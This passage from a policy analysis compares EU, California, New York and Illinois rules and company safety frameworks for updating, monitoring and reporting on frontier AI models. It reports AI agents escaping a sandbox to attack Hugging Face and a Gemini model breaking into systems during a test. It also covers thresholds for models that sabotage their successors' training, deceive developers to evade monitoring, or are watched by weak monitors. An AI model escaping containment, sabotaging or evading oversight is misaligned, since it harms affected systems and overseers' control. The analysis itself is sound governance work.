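The developer's own test of whether an update is substantial may not be final, because the duty applies to any substantially modified version and nothing in SB 53 makes the company's view conclusive. California's Attorney General could argue that an update was substantial even if the company's test found that it wasn't. To win, the state would need evidence of how much the model had changed, and the company would hold most of it.

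Under the Code, a company must revise its Model Report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Kwon and Casper object that this standard also relies on the company's judgement. But the AI Office, unlike the states, can compare an update with the conditions under which the company's original report said the justification would no longer hold. The company named those conditions before it had a reason to play down the change.

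The Code is also stricter about timing. If a deliberate change triggers a revision, the company must complete a full risk assessment and the revised report before releasing the change. This puts the duty at step 3 on the four-step scale.

A company may also have to revise its report even if it has changed nothing. For example, outside researchers may find a way around a filter that the safety argument relied on, as Amazon's researchers did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This may greatly weaken the argument for releasing the model. In such cases the Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for the revision.

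### How small updates can add up

Suppose the example developer makes five small updates instead of the one planned for December. Under its framework, an update is substantial if the model scores more than 5 percentage points higher on a hacking test than the previous version did.

| Date | Change | Score | Gain over previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2027 | Release | 30% | |
| 15 October | Further training | 34% | 4 points |
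| 15 November | More computing per answer | 38% | 4 points |
| 15 December | A tool for running programs | 42% | 4 points |
| 15 January 2028 | New system instructions | 46% | 4 points |
| 15 February | A weaker filter | 50% | 4 points |

By February the score has risen by 20 points, but no single update passes the developer's test, so by that test it never owes the states a new transparency report. It would have owed one if it had made all five changes on the same day. A better test would compare each version with the last one the developer had reported on. The November update would then require a report, because the score would be 8 points higher than at release.

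Kwon and Casper describe this problem for internal systems. Released models probably change less often, because customers dislike surprises, but the same calculation applies to them.

The Code limits the problem. If the developer wrote in its Model Report that its justification would fail at a score of 45%, it would have to reassess the model before releasing the January update. The developer must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework. These can depend on time, training, computing used per answer or access to tools, and a bad result can lead to a full assessment.

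A company must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. According to METR, the company should bring in outside evaluators at least that often too. The example developer's first six-month update would be due by 15 March 2028, five months after the first small change.

The company can skip a six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". For models released since the Code's publication, a reference model must have been through a full assessment, so the company can't dismiss a series of small changes by comparing each version only with the one before it.

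A fixed timetable could make safety staff spend weeks rewriting documents about a model that is no more dangerous than before, though the exceptions mostly prevent this. A more serious weakness is that the timetable covers only a company's most capable models. An older model that gains new tools every month has no six-month deadline, but the company must still revise its report if the safety argument fails.

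State laws have nothing similar for released models. Large developers must review their frameworks every year, but that review covers the policy rather than the model, and the three-month summaries cover only internal use.

### Updates that went wrong

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the company released it although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It later acknowledged that it had no pre-release test for flattery, and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

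xAI had trouble with system instructions. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and began publishing them. In July Grok praised Hitler after another change. xAI apologised, removed the instructions responsible, and said that the underlying language model was not the cause.

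Neither company issued a new safety report with these changes. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models and SB 53 did not apply yet. The current state laws might not have made much difference, because flattery and hateful posts fall far outside their definition of catastrophic risk, and a developer could reasonably leave system instructions out of its test.

The Code would be more likely to catch similar changes now. A Model Report must contain the system instructions and describe the model's tendencies, and the Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Still, a company would have to revise its report only if the change undermined the report's justification. OpenAI's tests hadn't shown a problem, so under this rule the company might have released the update anyway and revised its report after users complained.

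### Monitoring after release

The Code requires companies to keep gathering information about a model until they withdraw it from the market. They can use methods such as user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. If a company runs its own product on the model, it must also monitor the model in that product.

Companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on security and disclosure, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This is one of the Code's more useful provisions, since outsiders might notice a change that the company judged too small to report.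 The provision doesn't apply if the model is at least as safe as a reference model.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it identifies critical safety incidents and to do what it has described, but the law contains no general duty to monitor a released model. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, which is not required to review their reports.

### What counts as an incident, and who must hear about it

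The table gives the deadlines for a first report. In the state laws, a "critical safety incident" covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights, if these cause death or injury. The term also covers the deception described earlier, in which a model escapes its developer's monitoring.

| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
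|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | As above |
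| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

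New York and Illinois have the shorter deadline for most incidents, but the Code covers far more of them. Suppose a criminal uses a released model to break into a hospital's computers, and a patient dies as a result. Under the Code, the developer must report the death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and may have to report the break-in within five. The states probably wouldn't require a report. A person directed the attack, so the model was neither acting without supervision nor out of control, and nobody stole its weights.

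The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. Illinois's 72 hours run from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Accounts of New York's rule differ. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that reasonable belief also starts the clock there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's signing memo, under which the clock starts when the developer reaches a "determination" that an incident occurred. Under the memo's standard, a company could investigate for weeks before the deadline began to run.

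The EU also requires a company to report an incident even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. California allows but doesn't require a developer to amend its first report, which needs little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

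All of these duties can apply before release. The Code covers a model's entire lifecycle, and the states' reporting forms must record whether an incident involved internal use. An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits the Code's five-day category, but it does not clearly fit any of the states' definitions because nobody was hurt.

Companies don't have to file a separate report for a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Under the Code, though, a near miss can be a reason to revise the Model Report, even if it involved another company's similar model.

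### What ends when a developer publishes the weights

Protecting a model's weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them. The Code's security duties therefore end at that moment, and the state laws require frameworks to cover security only for "unreleased" weights.

The Code also exempts a model from its security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public. A company that publishes a model's weights can therefore free other companies from the duty to protect their weaker models. This makes sense if a thief would download the better model instead. But "capabilities" could be read as an overall comparison, so the exemption might also cover a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at something dangerous, where it makes less sense.

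The other duties continue but become much harder to carry out. A developer can't see what people do with copies on their own computers, so it has to rely on forums, research papers and news reports. It can't add a filter to those copies or recall them. It is also unclear when monitoring ends. The Code ends it when the model is retired from the market, but copies will keep circulating after the developer removes its download page. The Code suggests holding back the weights at first and widening access gradually, which would at least let the developer learn while it could still withdraw the model.

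If somebody modifies a published model and it causes harm, the original developer may know very little about what happened. New York's signing memo allows the developer to describe the limits of its knowledge in its incident report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) would have gone further by no longer treating the original developer as the frontier developer of a version that an unaffiliated person had modified. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the Senate adopted this amendment on 21 May along with two later ones, but the text that passed both houses omits the exemption.

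An Illinois developer must report incidents involving "its" frontier models, but it is debatable whether these include a copy that someone else has altered. In the EU, whoever altered the model becomes responsible for the modified version only if the change is significant, and few changes are under the Commission's one-third rule. For most modified copies, the original developer may be the only company with any reporting duty.

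### The example model's update

The example developer plans to let the model send email and run programs on customers' computers from 1 December 2027, without changing the model's weights.

Under the Code, the developer must decide in advance whether the tools undermine its September justification. If it had argued that the model was safe partly because the model could only give advice and a person had to carry out each step, the new tools would remove that protection. The developer would then need a full assessment and a revised Model Report before 1 December. If it allows the recommended 20 business days for testing, evaluators should start around the beginning of November.

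The AI Office may still see the report only after customers have the tools. The developer has five business days after approving a revised report internally to send it, so a report approved on 30 November would be due on 7 December. The developer could delay most of the contents further by sending an interim version.

In the three states, whether the developer must publish a transparency report for the update depends on the developer's own test. If the test covers new tools, the report is due by 1 December. If it covers only further training, the developer can release the update without a report, and the public may learn about the tools from an advertisement instead.

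Suppose that on 13 December the developer learns that the model, working unsupervised for a customer, has permanently disabled part of a regional power network, and that a person has died. It concludes the same day that it lost control of the model. These reports are then due:

| Date | Report |
|---|---|
| 15 December | AI Office, for the damage to the power network |
| 16 December | New York and Illinois |
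| 23 December | AI Office, for the death, if the first report did not cover it |
| 28 December | California |

If other people are still in danger, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the Code, the incident is itself a reason to revise the Model Report again. If the developer finds the risk is no longer acceptable, the Code requires it to restrict or withdraw the model, or otherwise fix the problem, before continuing.

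The developer doesn't have to update the Model Report in December if nothing goes wrong and it decides that the tools don't undermine its justification. It must still send the AI Office an updated report by 15 March 2028, unless it is about to release a more capable model or can show that the current one is as safe as a reference model. It can't skip this update by arguing that nothing has changed, because the model has had new tools since December.

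## How far do companies' own frameworks and technical standards go?

Many of the duties described so far require a company only to do what it has written in its own safety framework. In their frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI have written most about release, less about training and internal use, and almost nothing about which data to leave out. Some technical standards cover data selection, but they are voluntary and set no limits on a finished model's capabilities.

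### Voluntary frameworks and legal ones

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary framework and one written to satisfy the law. Anthropic's voluntary policy dates from September 2023, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The company wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53. Anthropic describes the scaling policy as its view of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it.

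OpenAI published the second version of its voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. On 28 May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in its scaling policy, the state would need another legal basis, such as the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

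Many other developers have voluntary policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. The elements it identifies include capability thresholds, protection of model weights, and safeguards for deployment.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold describes in advance something a model could do that would make severe harm much more likely. The company links each threshold to the safeguards it will need if a model reaches it. OpenAI's voluntary policy has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

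To check whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI starts with automated tests that measure a proxy for the dangerous ability. A low score helps rule out the ability. If the score is high, which doesn't prove that the model has the ability, the company considers slower and more expensive evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI says an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and the safeguards and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

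The final decision is a judgement, which OpenAI makes with some caution. It treats a test result as the minimum a model can do, since better tools might reveal more capability, and it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. By 1 September it was sure that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

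*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The company therefore had to work out much of its response when the model was already in its research clusters. A threshold of this kind signals that a response is needed, but the company still has to decide what that response will be.

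Thresholds also tend to take effect late. Reinforcement learning might give the example model a dangerous skill in the second week of June 2027, but the developer would find out only when it next ran the tests. If it tested just before release in September, its staff would have used the model all summer without knowing about the skill.

### What the companies commit to at each stage

The table compares Anthropic's voluntary policy with OpenAI's legal framework. The quoted words are the ones that decide how firm each commitment is.

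| Stage | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | No commitment to leave anything out | No commitment on content, only on protecting training data from theft |
| Checkpoints in training | No fixed tests | Risk assessment "may take place" during development |
| Before internal use | A senior official approves "relevant" decisions; a public analysis comes afterwards, for some models | The framework applies "in some cases" |
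| Before release | "We will publish an analysis" with a significantly more capable model | A model "is not deployed" if the remaining risk is too high |
| Updates | A new Risk Report every three to six months | "Will" decide every six months whether to update the Model Report; "may" run lighter tests |

Companies' frameworks and technical standards cover data selection less than any other stage. Anthropic's most relevant commitment applies once its models can automate AI research. It would then keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, including training data that conflicts with its published constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. That could catch an employee who secretly trained the model to be disloyal, but it would not flag virology papers that the company had chosen to include.

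OpenAI's firmest commitment concerns release, and even there the company decides how much risk is acceptable. Elsewhere its framework leaves the company a lot of discretion. For instance, OpenAI "may solicit" the views of outside experts, so it could consult none without breaking that part of the framework. The Code of Practice is stricter, since it requires outside evaluators unless an exception applies. OpenAI's own summary therefore understates what the company must do in Europe.

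Anthropic uses "will" more often, but mostly for commitments to publish information. It will report on its models' risks, explain whether the benefits justify them, and record any changes to its safeguards. Under the policy, no test result automatically blocks a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the official in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and what to do about it.

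The 2025 policies of the other four companies differ considerably. Microsoft planned to look for early signs of dangerous capabilities both during pretraining and before deployment. Meta committed to stop developing a model that reached its highest risk level, and not to release one at the level below. Google DeepMind extended its pre-release safety review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. xAI set numerical limits, for example on how often a model may answer restricted questions about biology. METR's comparison also lists a policy that Anthropic has since replaced, so some of these policies may have changed too.

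### Internal use and AI that speeds up AI research

Two of Anthropic's four thresholds deal mainly with what happens inside the company. One covers models that staff rely on so heavily, and that have so much access to sensitive systems, that the models could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successor or with the evidence about whether it is safe.

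The other threshold is for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company would also consider it crossed if AI progress became twice as fast and automation was a plausible cause.

Progress is twice as fast when one year brings what would previously have taken two. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain each year, doubling the rate would take an 81-fold gain in a single year. Anthropic compares the new rate with the fastest it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

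In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold would not be crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown in progress from computing power and human effort, even if progress would have been far slower without them. Its aim is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but AI could be doing a very large share of the company's research before the threshold applied. Until then, the sabotage threshold would have to cover the danger.

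OpenAI's voluntary policy also has a Critical level for self-improvement. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Companies will notice such an acceleration only once it is under way, so the test of research ability gives a more useful warning.

Crossing Anthropic's research threshold doesn't require the company to stop. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep much more thorough records of internal work, and systematically check how its models behave. It must get an outside review of its Risk Report only if the threshold has been crossed and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, can request a review at any time.

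Anthropic's most concrete commitment on internal models is to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. Suppose the example developer had the same rule. Staff start using the model on 1 July 2027, and the company makes that determination on 20 July. The analysis is due by 19 August, when staff have already used the model for seven weeks. That is still better than the confidential summary that the states receive on 30 September. But the 30 days begin only when the company makes the determination, and it has no deadline for doing so.

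If Anthropic starts using a high-risk model between two Risk Reports, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for risks that come from models getting around oversight. A model that helped an employee design a weapon would not clearly count as such a risk. The framework lets OpenAI approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, but no date or event triggers the assessment.

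Internal use can also reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few staff access to a model that works on long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered, so the company suspended access. It wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions instead of single steps, and then restored limited access. This is a good argument for starting internal use on a small scale, which neither company's framework requires.

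### How Anthropic's commitments have held

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level and the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

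By early 2026 the commitment was becoming hard to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked in the old one and making the company more accountable. The new version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

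The company argues that the total risk depends on every developer. It says that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. This argument has some merit, because a pause by one company does little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later.

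However, the original promise was valuable because it didn't depend on anyone else. Any developer can cite a competitor as its reason, and outsiders can't easily check whether that is true. Anthropic gave up the commitment before the situation it feared had arisen, as it conceded in the new policy.

Anthropic's policy still contains two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. It therefore has not promised to delay in the case that seems most likely, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards.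 Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often not have enough information to know which situation it is in.

Anthropic has changed its policy easily, issuing five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Many of the changes were small, and some made the policy stricter, such as giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside reviewers. An earlier change followed a minor breach. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline had led to rushed testing.

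The most detailed outside check came in October 2026, when METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk in July was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also saw examples, left out of the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence had suggested.

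A safety argument that depends on models being too weak to do much harm becomes less convincing with every new model. In its policy, Anthropic accepts that the case for safety may at first rely heavily on limited capabilities, and expects to need evidence about monitoring and behaviour later. METR's review suggests that this evidence isn't ready. But the review also shows that publishing risk reports can work, since METR had something specific to criticise and access to some of the missing information.

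On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had nevertheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

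None of these steps was a fixed requirement of version 3.4. The 14-day wait puts a gap between finishing a model and using it to build the next one, which no law discussed so far does. If the example developer also waited 14 days, staff could use the model for other work on 1 July but would have to wait until 15 July to use it for capabilities research.

The training delay may have little effect on the wider race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That supports Anthropic's claim that one company can't do much alone. But the delay could still be worthwhile if the company uses the six weeks to fix the weaknesses METR found.

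### What OpenAI and the others have done

OpenAI also paused some work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors.

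In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would cover training as well as deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in September, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify it. As a firm rule, it would be step 3 on the four-step scale, at a stage that most company policies barely cover. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier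 AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage, with sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse after release.

It is less clear who is in charge of all this. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The legal framework names the Head of Preparedness as one of the people who can propose changes to it, so a reorganisation could also affect how the framework is changed.

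OpenAI's policy included an exception for competitors before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite did. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, provided that it says so publicly and keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Much less is public about whether Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have kept their commitments. Google's disclosure that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test shows that a safeguard failed, but not whether Google broke its own policy. A company with a vague policy and few disclosures can look more reliable than Anthropic or OpenAI simply because critics have less information to judge it by.

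### When breaking a promise becomes illegal

Once a promise is in a large developer's legal framework, breaking it can lead to a fine, so the wording matters a great deal. Suppose the example developer is choosing between two sentences for its framework:

| Wording | Staff start using the model on 1 July 2027 without any hacking tests |
|---|---|
| "We will test every frontier model for hacking ability before internal use" | A violation in California and New York |
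| "We may test frontier models at appropriate points in development" | No violation |

A careful lawyer would recommend the second sentence. The law thus gives companies a reason to promise less, although New York's requirement to describe procedures "in detail" counteracts this, as does publicity, since customers and journalists can compare frameworks. Anthropic says the law also prevents companies from quietly abandoning such commitments when competition gets tougher.

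A company can still openly abandon the commitments in its framework. On 20 June, the example developer might drop its promise of testing. It could then let staff use the untested model on 1 July and publish the change on 20 July, the last of the 30 days that SB 53 allows. California could argue that the previously published version was still binding on 1 July, but the statute doesn't clearly settle this.

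One sentence in OpenAI's framework could test how binding these documents are. Its list of security measures includes "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in sealed environments with limited outgoing connections. OpenAI published this on 28 May 2026, and in July its agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. California could argue that OpenAI had not done what it described. OpenAI could answer that "by default" allows exceptions, or that an environment still counts as sealed even if a model finds a way out. California seems not to have raised the question so far, since the title page of its complaint doesn't cite SB 53.

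Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, credits SB 53 with holding developers to their own commitments, but argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is not enough. The evidence from the frameworks supports this, since a fine for breaking a commitment does little if the commitment is weak.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois will be the first of the three states to require independent audits of large developers. Each large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must understand the safety of frontier models and have no financial interest in the company. The auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

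The auditor examines whether the developer wrote and published a framework, followed it, and published the required transparency reports. According to METR, the audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any important deviations and the reasons for them, recommend corrections, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, but can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and make no copies.

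The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. The redacted version also goes to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. A developer that doesn't hire an auditor can be fined.

The audit covers procedure and not safety, so a company can pass it with a dangerous model. If a framework requires hacking tests before release, the auditor checks that the company ran the tests. If the model did alarmingly well on them and the company released it anyway, because its framework left the decision to the chief executive, the auditor would still report that the company had complied. Anthropic's own policy provides for a roughly annual outside review that also checks only procedure.

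Procedural audits are still useful because an auditor who reads internal records could discover that a company skipped a test, ignored its own deadline or described its safeguards inaccurately. At present, only an employee is likely to reveal such things. But the audits don't start until January 2028, by which time the developer will have trained the example model, used it internally for 76 days, released it and updated it.

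### ISO, NIST and European standards

Technical standards could fill some of the gaps by specifying what a good framework contains. The best-known is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and impacts, and correcting problems. Its annex of controls covers data, development, testing, deployment and operation. Under the data controls, a company documents the origin, quality and preparation of its data.

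ISO/IEC 42001 applies to almost any organisation that develops or uses AI, so a bank with a customer-service chatbot can follow the same standard as a frontier developer. A company can exclude controls if it justifies doing so, and the standard has no capability thresholds or minimum test scores. Independent bodies can certify a company, but the certificate covers its management system, not any particular model.

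The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework organises risk management under the headings govern, map, measure and manage, and covers a system from design and data collection to operation. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) adds more than 200 suggested actions, including assessing whether training data contains information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of the rules and standards covered so far, this comes closest to directly addressing dangerous knowledge in training data. But NIST suggests only that developers look for such information, and following the suggestion is voluntary.

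NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, which reached a second version in January 2025, is more relevant to frontier developers. It recommends predicting a model's dangerous capabilities before development, protecting the weights according to the risk, and releasing a model only once the developer has managed that risk. The companies' own frameworks already contain similar measures.

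European standards have more legal weight. If the EU formally recognises a standard under the AI Act, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. But the Commission's original request to the European standards bodies covered high-risk AI systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, not general-purpose models. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was on quality management for high-risk systems. The Act would also let providers of frontier models rely on a recognised standard, but for now they can use the Code of Practice instead.

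| Standard | Stages it covers | How specific it is | Must anyone follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Data to operation | General procedures | No |
| NIST framework and Generative AI Profile | Design and data to operation | Suggested actions, no pass marks | No |
| NIST draft on misuse | Before development to after release | Written for the most powerful models | No |
| European standards for high-risk systems | Mainly before and after those systems reach the market | More detailed, but for other products | No, but following a recognised standard makes compliance easier to show |

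Standards also enter the law through company frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework. OpenAI meets this partly by stating that ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework have informed its approach, which is so general that it would be almost impossible to violate. OpenAI is more specific about information security, where it names several ISO standards and independent audits, but these were designed to protect systems and data from people, not from a model that attacks from inside.

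If the example developer obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2027, the certifier might well ask how it had chosen its training data. The developer could produce a record of who had discussed removing the virology papers and who had decided to keep them. That record would be in order even though the developer would still train the model on the papers in March.

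## Should rules reach earlier, and would the bills before Congress do it?

Most of the binding duties described so far apply when a developer releases a model. The main bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would add several that apply before release, mostly to a developer's internal use of its models. It would not require a developer to leave anything out of its training data. Congress had passed neither this bill nor any competing bill by early December 2026.

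### Why duties gather at release

The AI Risk Initiative at MIT studied AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, using a language model to judge which of six stages each document covers. The stages run from planning and design to operation and monitoring, and come from a classification by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment and operation, and less often with data collection and processing. A few risks, such as security flaws and loss of privacy, come up at every stage. Risks specific to frontier AI tend to get little attention or come up at only a few stages.

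This is fairly weak evidence about frontier models. MIT's summary gives no count of documents or mentions, so the size of the difference is unclear. The mapping may also count a passing remark in a strategy paper the same as a ban. AGORA covers AI in general, including its use in farming and real estate. The OECD's list has no separate stage for internal deployment, so the mapping can't show how often rules don't cover it.

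Kwon and Casper, who identified the three gaps in rules on internal use, think legislators took their assumptions from product regulation. Those assumptions are that a company develops a product before selling it, that the danger comes from customers using it, and that the law applies when the product enters the market. Kwon and Casper think the gaps persist because of problems with measurement, incentives and access to information.

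A released model is fairly easy to measure because customers want it to stay the same from week to week. An internal system may call on other models, change the code they depend on and start new training runs, so it is hard to say where one system ends and the next begins. Developers also have strong incentives to use AI internally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A rule that slowed internal use would hinder such a company much more than paperwork at launch. Officials also learn about internal models mainly from the developer.

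Early regulation is still possible. Kwon and Casper point out that American drug companies must send regulators detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing, long before they can sell the drug. But drug trials are easier to supervise than AI development because each one tests a particular treatment for a particular purpose.

### The case for earlier duties

The break-in at Hugging Face showed that harm can happen before release, and it quickly affected the debate in Congress. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models to the bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

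Early choices are also hard to undo. If the example developer decided in September 2027 that it should have removed the virology papers, it would have to repeat three months of pretraining. It would face that decision just before a launch it had already paid for. Removing the papers in January would have cost very little.

Kwon and Casper add that internal deployment is "upstream" of release, so decisions that no outsider can examine affect what the public gets and how soon. A regulator that looked only at the finished product might never see the internal model that wrote the software used to train it.

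### The case against

Duties that apply earlier in development could burden research. Developers train many experimental models and throw most of them away, and staff may change an internal system every day. If each change required a report, safety teams would spend much of their time writing reports, and officials would not have time to read them. A high computing threshold exempts most experiments, but not daily changes to a frontier model.

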